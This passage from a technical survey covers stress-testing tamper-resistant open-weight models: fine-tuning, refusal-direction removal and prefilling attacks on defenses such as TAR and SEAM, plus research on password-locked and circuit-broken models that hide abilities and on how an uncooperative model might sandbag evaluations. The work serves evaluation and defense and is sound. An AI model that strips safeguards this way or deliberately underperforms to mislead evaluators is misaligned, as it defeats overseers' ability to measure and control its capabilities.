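Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine safety and general ability in a single number. At each point $t$ during an attack of $T$ steps, they multiply the error rate on WMDP-Bio, $S(t)$, by the average accuracy on three general tests, $K(t)$. The final score is in effect the average of this product over the whole attack:

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,K(t)\,dt$$

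Multiplying the two numbers prevents a broken model from getting a high score for safety alone. Among eleven models attacked for 500 steps, the TAR model came last with 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161). Guessing on every four-option question would score about $0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$, so TAR did worse than guessing by either figure. Its average error rate on WMDP-Bio was 91.7%. A model that lacked the knowledge but could still answer would be wrong only about 75% of the time, so the TAR model was probably failing to give valid answers.

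The ranking is less informative about the other models. The top two, Phi-3 Mini and a small Qwen model, had no special defense. Any model that does well on general questions and badly on hazardous biology gets a high score, whether or not a defense caused the difference. The model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, a gap too small to mean much with only 100 questions per test.

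Average performance over an attack can understate the worst case, because an attacker can stop at whichever step the model performs best. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that performance sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, so an evaluator who tests only the first and last checkpoints could miss the most dangerous one.

### Searching for the strongest attack

After these checks, the evaluator has to look for attacks that nobody has tried on this defense. A long list of attacks can still cover few methods. The first version of the TAR paper reported average results against 28 attacks, but Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeated TAR, so the most successful method had a weight of only one fourteenth in the average.

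Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make the search for attack settings systematic. They ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, and software used the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones. It varied the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the length of training, the schedule, the prompt format and, where relevant, the size of the LoRA matrices.

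Limiting the loss of general ability to a tenth of the model's original MMLU-Pro score made a large difference. Without this limit, the search on one eight-billion-parameter Qwen model chose an attack that lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by about 41 points. Even with the limit, the first version of TamperBench found worst-case harmfulness above 0.68 for all 21 models, including the five with special defenses.

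TAR did provide some protection. According to one of the two automatic graders that Hossain and colleagues used, the TAR model's harmfulness averaged 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for undefended Llama 3. After these attacks, it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, while the undefended model refused 10% and the other four defended models refused roughly 9% to 13%. An attacker who tried only a few attacks would therefore be more likely to fail against TAR than against the other defenses, even though a thorough search found an attack that worked.

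TAR again greatly reduced the model's ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the other defended models scored at least 40%. It gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses, but a more lenient grader that accepted written-out answers raised its score only to 24%. The limit on lost ability is relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacker who got full compliance from the TAR model would still have a much weaker model than one who attacked ordinary Llama.

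The strength of the attacks affected which defense looked best. The first version of TamperBench named Triplet, a defense that groups harmful prompts together in the model's internal activations, as the most promising, with a 0.25 reduction in average harmfulness. Some of the most successful attacks in that version used data that were only 2% harmful, a mixture designed to get past the moderation of an online fine-tuning service. Someone who has the weights doesn't have to get past moderation, so the later version used only harmful examples. Triplet's average harmfulness was then 0.70, against 0.76 for the undefended model, a reduction of only 0.06, though the two versions may have used different graders for these figures.

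Defenses also did better when Hossain and colleagues deliberately weakened the attacks. In a separate check, a weak attack also made Booster, which trains a model so that a single harmful step has little effect, look good. The attack raised an undefended Llama 2 model's score only to 0.18, and the Booster version scored 0.03. Before drawing conclusions from a defended model's low score, an evaluator should confirm that the same attack is highly effective against the undefended model.

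Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. The first version of TamperBench measured general ability with only 140 questions. For a model that gets 44% right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{140}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4.2 points, while the permitted loss of a tenth is 4.4 points. Chance could thus decide whether a borderline attack qualified. The choice of grader matters as well. One Qwen model averaged 0.84 after attack by one grader and 0.72 by the other, so a fixed threshold for "harmful" means little unless the evaluator also names the grader.

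Weak models can also look resistant when they are only incompetent. After attack, the smallest Qwen base model had a lower harmfulness score than one with eight billion parameters (0.76 against 0.84). It refused about as rarely, but its answers were less specific and convincing. Grading refusal separately from answer quality prevents this mistake.

### Attacks without fine-tuning

Defenses that only protect a model's refusals leave its harmful knowledge in place. The weight edit that Kuo and colleagues used against SEAM works because refusal in many models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. They also tested the edit on the version of TAR that protects refusals, and tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a cooperative answer and lets the model continue.

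The table gives the percentage of harmful BeaverTails requests that got a harmful answer from a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

| Defense | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |

The edit doesn't follow a gradient, so it never triggers the damage that SEAM builds in. The edited SEAM model scored 61.5% on MMLU, only 1.5 points lower than before the edit.

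These figures use the best of up to 96 versions of the edit for each request. Kuo and colleagues also chose one version in advance, using other prompts, and applied it to every request. SEAM still gave harmful answers to 58% of requests, so it had no effective defense against the method. TAR gave harmful answers to only 6%, about the same as without an attack.

TAR's advantage may depend on how the evaluator grades the answers. In another experiment, where Kuo and colleagues used a different automatic judge and a separate set of BeaverTails requests, removing the refusal direction succeeded against TAR 83% of the time and against SEAM 98% of the time. The paper also gives conflicting success rates against TAR on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 33% in one table and 77% in another. The evidence that SEAM fails this test is good, but TAR's result needs repeating.

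Prefilling was much weaker on the larger Llama model, but on a small Qwen model with SEAM it raised the success rate from 1% to 34%, more than removing the refusal direction did. Both methods take so little compute that an evaluator could reasonably try them on a model that mainly refuses before doing any fine-tuning. They are less relevant when a developer has filtered the hazardous knowledge out of the training data, since turning off refusals can't restore facts the model never learned.

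Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. Abliteration is the common name for removing the refusal direction. During training, ART simulates this edit and adjusts the original weights so that the edited model becomes worse at producing harmful text. ART follows the same logic as TAR but simulates a different attack, and it can be added to other defenses.

ART weakened the attack but did not stop it. On a small Gemma model from Google, it reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 49% without another defense, from 80% to 64% with SEAM, and from 76% to 55% with TAR. It also made the otherwise undefended model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On the larger Llama model, fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART. Combining ART with TAR lowered that rate to 43%, but removing the refusal direction still worked 67% of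 the time.

### Claimed resistance and the cost of an attack

Papers on these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Hossain and colleagues, citing a review of the field, say outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. Stephen Casper, who led that review, gave an even lower estimate in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025). According to a summary of the talk, current techniques resist "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps.

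Some of the gap comes from the tests already described, in which outsiders changed the seed, schedule or method and the defense failed early. Steps are also a poor unit of comparison because the amount of text processed per step can vary greatly. Dahlgren and Muhamed's attacks ran for 500 steps with 8 passages per step, or 4,000 passages in total. Two of the three attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated on TAR ran for 1,000 steps with 64 passages per step, or 64,000 in total. A claim of resistance should therefore include the learning rates and the numbers of steps, tokens and trials.

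Defenders can reply that a defense doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Qi and colleagues accept that the methods they broke may still make an attack harder in some cases. They compare a well-stated claim about a defense to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and buyers can decide whether that is long enough. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that defenses can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

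The strength of this reply depends on how much time and money the defense adds to an attack. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At that price, making an attack ten times longer would hardly deter a serious attacker. A defense that forces the attacker to search through many settings adds more, because each failed trial takes time and someone has to recognize the failure. Such a defense could also stop people who would give up after one attempt with standard software.

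With open weights, though, only one person has to succeed, because that person can publish the modified model for everyone else to download for free. According to the summary of Casper's talk, Hugging Face already hosts about 7,000 models fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards. Making the attack harder therefore protects best when the attacker has a reason to keep the result private, or when each new harmful use requires a new attack.

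Partial resistance may be more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even if the user doesn't intend it. These users don't repeat the training with different seeds or search for the settings that do the most harm, so a defense that fails against a determined attacker could still protect them. Qi and colleagues count this as progress, provided developers state clearly which kind of protection they claim.

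## What fine-tuning recovers from models with hidden abilities

An evaluator who fine-tunes an unfamiliar model doesn't know how high its score could have gone. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do badly under normal conditions and well under a condition that only they know, and then try to restore the good performance without using that condition. Let $a_0$ be the locked model's accuracy, $a_1$ its accuracy under the secret condition, and $a$ its accuracy after elicitation. The share of the hidden ability recovered is

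$$R = \frac{a - a_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery. A value above 1 means that the elicitation also taught the model something or brought out ability that the secret condition had not.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the usual way of doing this. They trained a strong model on two kinds of examples at once:

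$$D = \{(x,\ y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x,\ y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a good answer, and $y_{\text{weak}}$ is an answer from a much weaker model. The trained model imitates the weak model unless the prompt contains the password. For example, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate Pythia-1B, an older one-billion-parameter model, on coding problems.

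The locked abilities were coding, competition math, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU's general-knowledge questions. For the first three tasks, which have long answers, many passes over a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer is a single letter, which carries at most two bits of information and is easy to memorize. A page of working code gives the model much more evidence of what the trainer wants.

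The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below its own performance with the password, however many examples it was trained on. This is a problem for evaluators whose best demonstrators are weaker than the model they are testing. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

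Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations can fail to recover a model's full ability if the model can't imitate them well. On the task of explaining code mistakes, training on reference explanations left a large gap between the recovered performance and the hidden ability. Training on explanations from the model that had supplied the strong behavior closed the gap, but an outside evaluator wouldn't have that model.

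Demonstrations did not have to cover the whole hidden ability. Training on one area of math restored performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password. On MMLU, the results depended on the subject. But demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked were not very effective, so an evaluator has to guess roughly where a model is underperforming. At the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor and colleagues used a single correct demonstration to restore underperforming models. One model's score on hacking tasks rose by about 35 points, while the password had raised it by only 13.

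### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Evaluators often can't write a good answer but can recognize one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several forms of RL, including expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model attempted 640 problems, a grader marked the attempts, and the model trained on the best 64.

The method depends on the locked model sometimes succeeding. If it solves 10% of problems, a round gives about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. If it solves one in a thousand, more than half of the rounds give no correct answers, and in those rounds the model trains on 64 randomly chosen failures. The experimental results are consistent with this. RL recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes when the answers of the weak model it imitated were good enough. RL did much worse on math when the locked model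 imitated Pythia-1B, which could hardly solve the problems, and it recovered nothing when the locked model produced random tokens.

Models trained on mediocre demonstrations before RL often reached high performance in fewer steps than with RL alone, because the demonstrations gave RL some successes to build on. A model could be trained to avoid such successes. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) made models that resisted RL in this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks.

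### How far password-locked models resemble real ones

Password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues specially trained the strong behavior before hiding it, so it was probably easier to recover than an ability that a model picked up in pretraining and never used. They also added the lock by fine-tuning, which may make only shallow changes.

They checked the second concern with small models of 18 million parameters that applied sequences of simple functions to strings of digits. Models that had been locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the total was still small. This suggests that unlocking a more deeply locked model requires more data, but that a deeper lock doesn't by itself defeat fine-tuning. None of these models had a defense against fine-tuning, however, and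 Greenblatt and colleagues name self-destructing models as a defense that a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor might use.

### Circuit breaking on top of the password

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a harder test by applying circuit breaking to password-locked models, so that a missing password changed the models' internal activations as well as their answers. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities in the 2025 study, but activation steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

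Steering usually adds a fixed amount of some direction to a model's activations. Le and colleagues think it failed because it did not move the activations far enough. They found the direction $v$ that separates locked from unlocked activations, and instead of adding to it, they set the activation $h$ to the value $t^*$ that it has along that direction when the model answers honestly:

$$h \leftarrow h + (t^* - h^\top v)\,v$$

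In one small Qwen model, the value was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the value had moved about 60% of the way, to roughly +30, and then rose sharply, so setting the value to zero did little. An evaluator who tried a few small changes to the value would have seen almost no change in accuracy and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

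On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this edit recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Adding random noise to the weights, which other researchers had proposed as a way to expose hidden abilities, recovered at most 3%. The edit needs examples of honest behavior to find $t^*$, and Le and colleagues used the password to get them. When they estimated the direction without it, they recovered only about 28%.

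Circuit breaking made the hidden ability harder to recover. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Le and colleagues built, fine-tuning and every form of steering they tried recovered at most 19%. With the password, the model scored within four points of the original, so the ability was almost intact and an evaluator without the password would have badly underestimated it.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) offers an explanation. In an ordinary locked model, early layers encode whether to underperform as a value along one direction, and a later layer uses that value to determine the answer. An edit at a single layer between the two unlocked the model in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. A circuit-broken model rewrites its activations at many successive layers, so later layers undo any single edit. Tan and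 colleagues could still restore the full ability by feeding stored activations from the password into every layer's attention, which confirmed that the ability was in the weights. The exact password mattered little.

### Conflicting results for fine-tuning

Circuit breaking doesn't always block fine-tuning. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game*, each in two versions, one built from a base Mistral model and one from an instruction-tuned one. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the methods that change weights, the figures are averages over five runs.

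| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The last row is the paper's own method, which compares the model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) under honest and underperforming conditions. It then trains a few added parameters on the heads whose coordination with related heads drops most.

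Fine-tuning and prefilling both did about as well on the circuit-broken base model as the best method did on the password-locked version, so circuit breaking added little resistance to either. The instruction-tuned version resisted elicitation much more, and no method exceeded 40%. Some of that shortfall could be a real loss of ability, since Niyigaba and colleagues don't report scores with the password alongside these figures.

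The results for password-locked models are more surprising, because simple prompts beat both kinds of fine-tuning, although fine-tuning had recovered almost everything in Le and colleagues' tests. Too little training data is a plausible reason. Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from MMLU questions and used only four in their main experiments. If they used as few here, the models were trained on far fewer examples than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuned scores also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning on the base model.

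In this case, prompting gave higher scores than fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had not recovered all of the model's ability. An evaluator should therefore keep running prompt-based tests after starting to fine-tune.

The way an evaluator reads the answers can also lead them to overestimate how much ability was recovered. Le and colleagues applied their edit to one of the released circuit-broken models and compared the probabilities of the answer letters. By that measure, they had recovered 89% of the hidden ability. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent answers accounted for a recovery of only 35%.

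### How well tampering predicts prompt attacks

A developer who keeps the weights private mainly has to worry about what prompts can elicit, but nobody can test every prompt. Che and colleagues asked whether tampering with a model could reveal what an evaluator's untried prompts would. They knew roughly how much ability was hidden in their models because they had the original model's score.

The five prompt-based attacks included automated searches for effective token strings, another language model that rewrote its prompts after each failure, and a prompt written by a person. The six tampering attacks were shifting the model's input embeddings, shifting its internal activations, pruning (deleting less important weights), fine-tuning with LoRA on harmless text, fine-tuning with LoRA on biology, and fine-tuning all the weights on biology. The table shows the best-scoring model from five of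 the eight unlearning methods. WMDP-Bio scores are percentages, and MT-Bench scores are out of ten.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

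The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

The success of the milder attacks (shifting embeddings or activations, pruning, and training on harmless text) correlated with the success of prompt attacks. Harmful fine-tuning on biology was less useful for predicting which models were vulnerable to prompt attacks, but it nearly always did at least as well as the best prompt. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate should therefore use harmful fine-tuning, and one who wants to rank models by their vulnerability to prompts should add the milder attacks. In a regression with four predictors, including tampering results modestly raised the correlation with the most successful prompt attack, from 0.77 to 0.83.

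The predictions were weaker for the UK AI Security Institute's private attack, which is the better test of unseen prompts. Che and colleagues also tested nine models trained to refuse or comply. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but there were too few models to show a reliable correlation.

### Tampering tests on tamper-resistant models

The finding is much less certain for models built to resist tampering. In the table, the best tampering attack beat the best prompt by 23 to 38 points on RMU, RepNoise, ELM and circuit breaking, but by 7 on TAR. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's score by more than ten points.

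TAR also had almost no influence on the correlations, because Che and colleagues weighted each model by a score for removing biology knowledge without damaging other abilities. Their best TAR model scored 0.09 because it could barely hold a conversation, while the best models from six of the other methods scored between 0.73 and 0.96. This weighting makes sense for finding useful defenses, but it means the correlations mostly describe models on which fine-tuning works.

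Qi and colleagues' results suggest that 36% was far too low, since their longer attacks on TAR exceeded 60% and a chat format alone gave more than 45%. The studies may have used different versions of TAR, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show how the prompt score could exceed the tampering score. This will happen if a defense blocks short fine-tuning runs but leaves a gap in its protection against prompts, and the tampering score will then no longer be a conservative estimate.

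The undefended Llama model is a milder example. The best prompt attack on it reached 75%, and the best tampering attack reached 71%. The model had no suppressed knowledge for fine-tuning to restore, and a good prompt did more than fine-tuning to improve its use of the knowledge it already showed.

### Telling uncovered knowledge from taught knowledge

A high score after fine-tuning can also mislead, because the model may have learned the answers from the evaluator. In the password experiments, the model's good performance with the password proves that it had the ability before fine-tuning. For a model with no known password, the best substitute is Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on some facts and asks it about others.

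This test works only if the facts used for retraining are unrelated to the facts used for testing. Deeb and Roger used the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little overlap, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that tested skills or relied on the same information. For each dataset, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They tried six learning rates and kept the best result.

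They also made a set of invented people with random birth years, which no model could know or work out. After retraining on some of these people, a model that had never seen any of the birth years before scored at most 31.2% on the held-out people. Guessing would give 25%, so the retraining taught the model little or nothing about them. Picking the best of many runs may account for much of the difference. An evaluator can run the same control on new invented facts to see how high a score can rise without hidden knowledge.

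Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, which compares the retrained model's accuracy with the original's, somewhat overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 70%, a model that knows nothing gets a recovery rate of 36%. The reported minimum of 88% would then correspond to an accuracy of about 62%, or 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing. This correction doesn't change the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still there.

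Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on the invented birth years, applied unlearning, and then ran the same test. For two of three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which could be little more than guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse. Developers who test unlearning on facts they have just added may therefore overestimate how well it removes knowledge from pretraining.

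Retraining on some facts might fail to bring back others if the model hides each fact separately. To test this, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide the birth years of some invented people while still giving those of others. They put the facts in the first half of the network and allowed the unlearning to change only the second half, so they knew the facts were still there. Accuracy on the hidden birth years fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. They still expect the retraining test to miss knowledge if a defense hides each fact in a different part of the model.

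Deeb and Roger also applied the test to a model trained with RepNoise, a defense built to resist fine-tuning, and recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original model in the same way. They searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than they did for ordinary unlearning.

Skills are harder to test because they don't divide into unrelated facts. Training on some programming problems improves performance on others even if the model had no hidden ability. Le and colleagues' edit avoids this problem because setting one number at each of a few layers can hardly teach a model to program. The edit recovered 92% to 105% of the hidden ability on three password-locked models specialized in code, but only 39% on a general model. In other tests, a direction found using school science questions recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on WMDP, without any training on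 hazardous material. But the evaluator needs examples of honest behavior from a model with the same kind of lock. When Le and colleagues took the direction from a model that had only been prompted to underperform, it recovered almost nothing from a password-locked model.

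## Setting an upper limit for a model that may resist fine-tuning

An evaluator can treat their best score as an upper limit only if they can argue that nobody within a stated budget would do much better. Resistance to fine-tuning weakens that argument, because a low score may mean only that the attack failed. How much this matters depends on whose behavior the evaluator is trying to predict.

### Standing in for a misuser or for an uncooperative model

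Evaluators sometimes stand in for a person who would misuse the model, and sometimes for the model itself, which might perform worse in tests than in deployment. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, treats these as separate problems that need separate arguments.

For a human misuser, evaluators can set the limit by comparing their own team's labor and skill with the attacker's. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the likely lone-wolf terrorists combined. If such a team can't break a defense, a lone attacker probably can't either, so the defense has lowered the limit.

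An uncooperative model could show its full ability in deployment without further training, so in this case fine-tuning is only a way to measure that ability. A defense that blocks fine-tuning hides the ability from the evaluator but does not make it less likely to appear in use. A failed fine-tuning attack can therefore support a low upper limit on misuse without setting any limit on what the model might do by itself.

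Redwood Research sets out three conditions that must hold for fine-tuning to expose an uncooperative model. The model must underperform on the training tasks as well as on the test, training must penalize the underperformance, and training must remove the behavior it penalizes. Tamper resistance breaks the third condition, but the first two can fail for more ordinary reasons. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, such as colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, training never corrects the underperformance. A model may also recognize that the demonstrations are not its own writing, so it could imitate them well in training and still underperform when it writes its own answers.

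Human demonstrations can also be a poor target for fine-tuning. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, so training the agents to work like people might make them perform worse.

A developer can try to avoid the problem by arguing that the model cannot strategically underperform. Redwood Research found that argument plausible for the models available at the time, but it is weaker now. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

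### The attacker's budget

A budget for a human attacker should cover computing time, data, skill and the number of attempts. It should also cover the tools and documents the attacker can give the model, because even a model trained on filtered data can answer questions using a paper in its prompt.

Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI describe four kinds of attacker. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and don't change the weights. Skilled developers have one machine and public LoRA tools. Professional teams can fine-tune every weight and build software around the model. Well-resourced actors have data, money and computing power comparable to an AI company's.

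A professional team can publish a version of an open-weight model with the safeguards removed, so the upper limit for ordinary users depends on the strongest attacker who is willing to share such a version.

Evaluators should also date the budget, because attack methods improve. A developer that keeps its weights private can repeat the evaluation every few months and withdraw the model if the score rises too far. Open weights can't be withdrawn, so the original estimate has to remain valid as attacks improve. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could match the efforts of the entire machine learning research community, so a limit for an open-weight model should at least name the methods that were public at the time of the evaluation.

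### Choosing attacks and repeating them

The attacks should differ in method and not only in settings. Earlier failures of defenses suggest a minimum set:

- Several prompt formats, worked examples and prefilled answers, which can reveal knowledge that a defense hides only from one kind of question.
- An edit that removes the refusal direction, which avoids defenses that react to gradients.
- Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can restore suppressed knowledge but cannot teach the target subject.
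- Full fine-tuning on the target subject, including low learning rates and a long warm-up.
- LoRA, with its own search over learning rates.
- Reinforcement learning with tools, if the danger lies in carrying out tasks rather than in recalling facts.

The next decision is how often to repeat each attack. If a run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ runs fail is

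$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose one run in five succeeds, depending only on the random order of the data. Five runs then all fail with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. An evaluator who stopped there would have a one in three chance of missing an attack that works. To bring that chance below 5%, the evaluator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.8} \approx 13.4$$

which means 14 runs. Rarer successes need many more:

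| Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that five runs all fail | Runs needed to bring the chance of missing it below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

The number of runs the attacker makes also matters. If an attack works in 5% of runs, an evaluator who makes 14 runs has about a 50% chance of never seeing it succeed, but an attacker who makes 100 runs will almost certainly succeed at least once.

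This calculation covers only the settings tested, because $p$ is specific to one combination of method, data, learning rate and schedule. Another combination has its own $p$, and repeating the original attack gives no information about it. Suppose one of 14 settings always succeeds and the other 13 always fail. An evaluator who picks one setting at random and runs it 14 times has a one in 14 chance of finding the weakness. Running each setting once would certainly find it. The choice of setting mattered in this way for TAR, where Qi and colleagues made an unreliable attack consistent by lengthening the warm-up. When runs are expensive, it usually makes sense to try many settings a few times each and then repeat the most promising ones.

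The runs must also be independent. If the software never shuffles the data, as in the original RepNoise code, 14 runs amount to one run.

### Why the limit should use the maximum

An upper limit based on the average score across attacks can be too low. TAR's biosecurity model had a reported average score of 35.2% after 26 attacks. If a developer had set the limit by adding a ten-point margin to that average, and released any model with a limit below 50%, the TAR model would have passed at 45.2%. When Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR, the best run of each of three attacks exceeded 60%.

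The two results are not directly comparable because the evaluated checkpoints may differ, and the re-tests ran for 1,000 steps while most of the original attacks ran for 500. But the original data alone are enough to reject the limit. Eight of the 26 attacks exceeded the average, and the best reached 68%, so taking the maximum instead of the average would have exposed the problem.

Averages are also easy to lower by adding useless attacks. If the designers had added another 26 that each left the model at 25%, the average would have fallen to 30.1%, while the maximum would have stayed at 68%.

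The evaluator should take the highest score across every attack and every checkpoint at which the model is still useful to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues attacked a Qwen model protected by the defense VAA. At the highest learning rate, its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while its general score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. Testing only the final checkpoint would have measured a model that had lost most of its usefulness.

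The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate a model's true accuracy. On an 868-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If 26 attacks all left the model at that level and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 3.4 points too high on average. An evaluator can correct for this by choosing the best attack on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other. For a safety limit, though, overestimating accuracy is fairly harmless.

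### Checking that the training worked

A low maximum is informative only if the attacks did what the evaluator intended. The table compares the results an evaluator should expect if the model lacks the ability, if a defense is resisting fine-tuning, and if the run was faulty.

| Sign | Model lacks the ability | Defense resists | Faulty run | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls smoothly, but the test score hardly rises | Jumps and stays high, or hardly moves | Hardly moves if the learning rate is too low, jumps if it is too high | A model can memorize the training text, so a falling loss does not prove that training reached the hidden ability |
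| Gradient spikes | None at a sensible learning rate | Large in the first steps with a steep defense, none with a flat one | Large if the learning rate is too high or the warm-up too short | The evidence comes mainly from TAR, so a smooth gradient doesn't rule out other defenses |
| General ability after training | Mostly unchanged | Collapses with a self-damaging defense, mainly when the data covers the target subject | Falls whatever the subject | Gentle attacks may do no damage, and the released model may already have been weak |
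| Held-out items unrelated to the training items | Near guessing | Near guessing until an attack succeeds, then well above it | Near guessing | Only recovery is conclusive, and hidden links between items can imitate it |
| Same procedure on an undefended or comparable model | Control improves | Control improves | Control also fails to improve | Settings that suit the control may not suit the defended model |

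No row separates all three explanations. The control model is the best way to detect a faulty run, but it gives the same result for inability and resistance. An evaluator can separate those two by training the model on facts about the target subject and then asking about the same facts. A model that never learned the subject should still learn what it is taught. The strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly after 293 steps. If a model learns harmless facts at a normal rate but cannot learn hazardous ones under any settings, a defense is the likelier explanation. If it learns the hazardous facts too, that is weaker evidence against a defense, because a defense might let the model learn new facts while still hiding old ones.

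Low harmfulness after an attack can be hard to interpret, as one result from Zloczower and colleagues shows. When they applied VAA to the chat model Zephyr, harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any of three learning rates. The attack was sound, since at the highest learning rate it raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 in another Zephyr model, protected by CTRAP. But the VAA model's general score was only 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for undefended Zephyr, so general damage may explain part of its apparent safety. Each learning rate was also tested only once. If each run had a one in five chance of success, all three would fail about half the time.

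### The margin and the untested attacks

Since no search is complete, the limit should be higher than the best score found. Redwood Research accepts that elicitation may leave some underperformance, provided a safety margin allows for it. Choosing the size of that margin is difficult.

Models with deliberately hidden abilities offer one way to calibrate it. Let $a_0$ be the score before the attack and $a$ the best score after it. If the same procedure recovered a share $R$ of the hidden ability in test models, the estimate for the full ability is

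$$a_1 = a_0 + \frac{a - a_0}{R}$$

A model might score 28% before the attack and 36% after it. In Le and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning recovered at least 90% of the hidden ability from password-locked models, which would put this model's upper limit at about 37%. On their circuit-broken model, fine-tuning and steering recovered at most 19%, which would put the limit at about 70%. The margin above the 36% score is one point or 34, depending on which test model the real one resembles. An evaluator who knows nothing about the model's defenses has no good basis for choosing the smaller margin.

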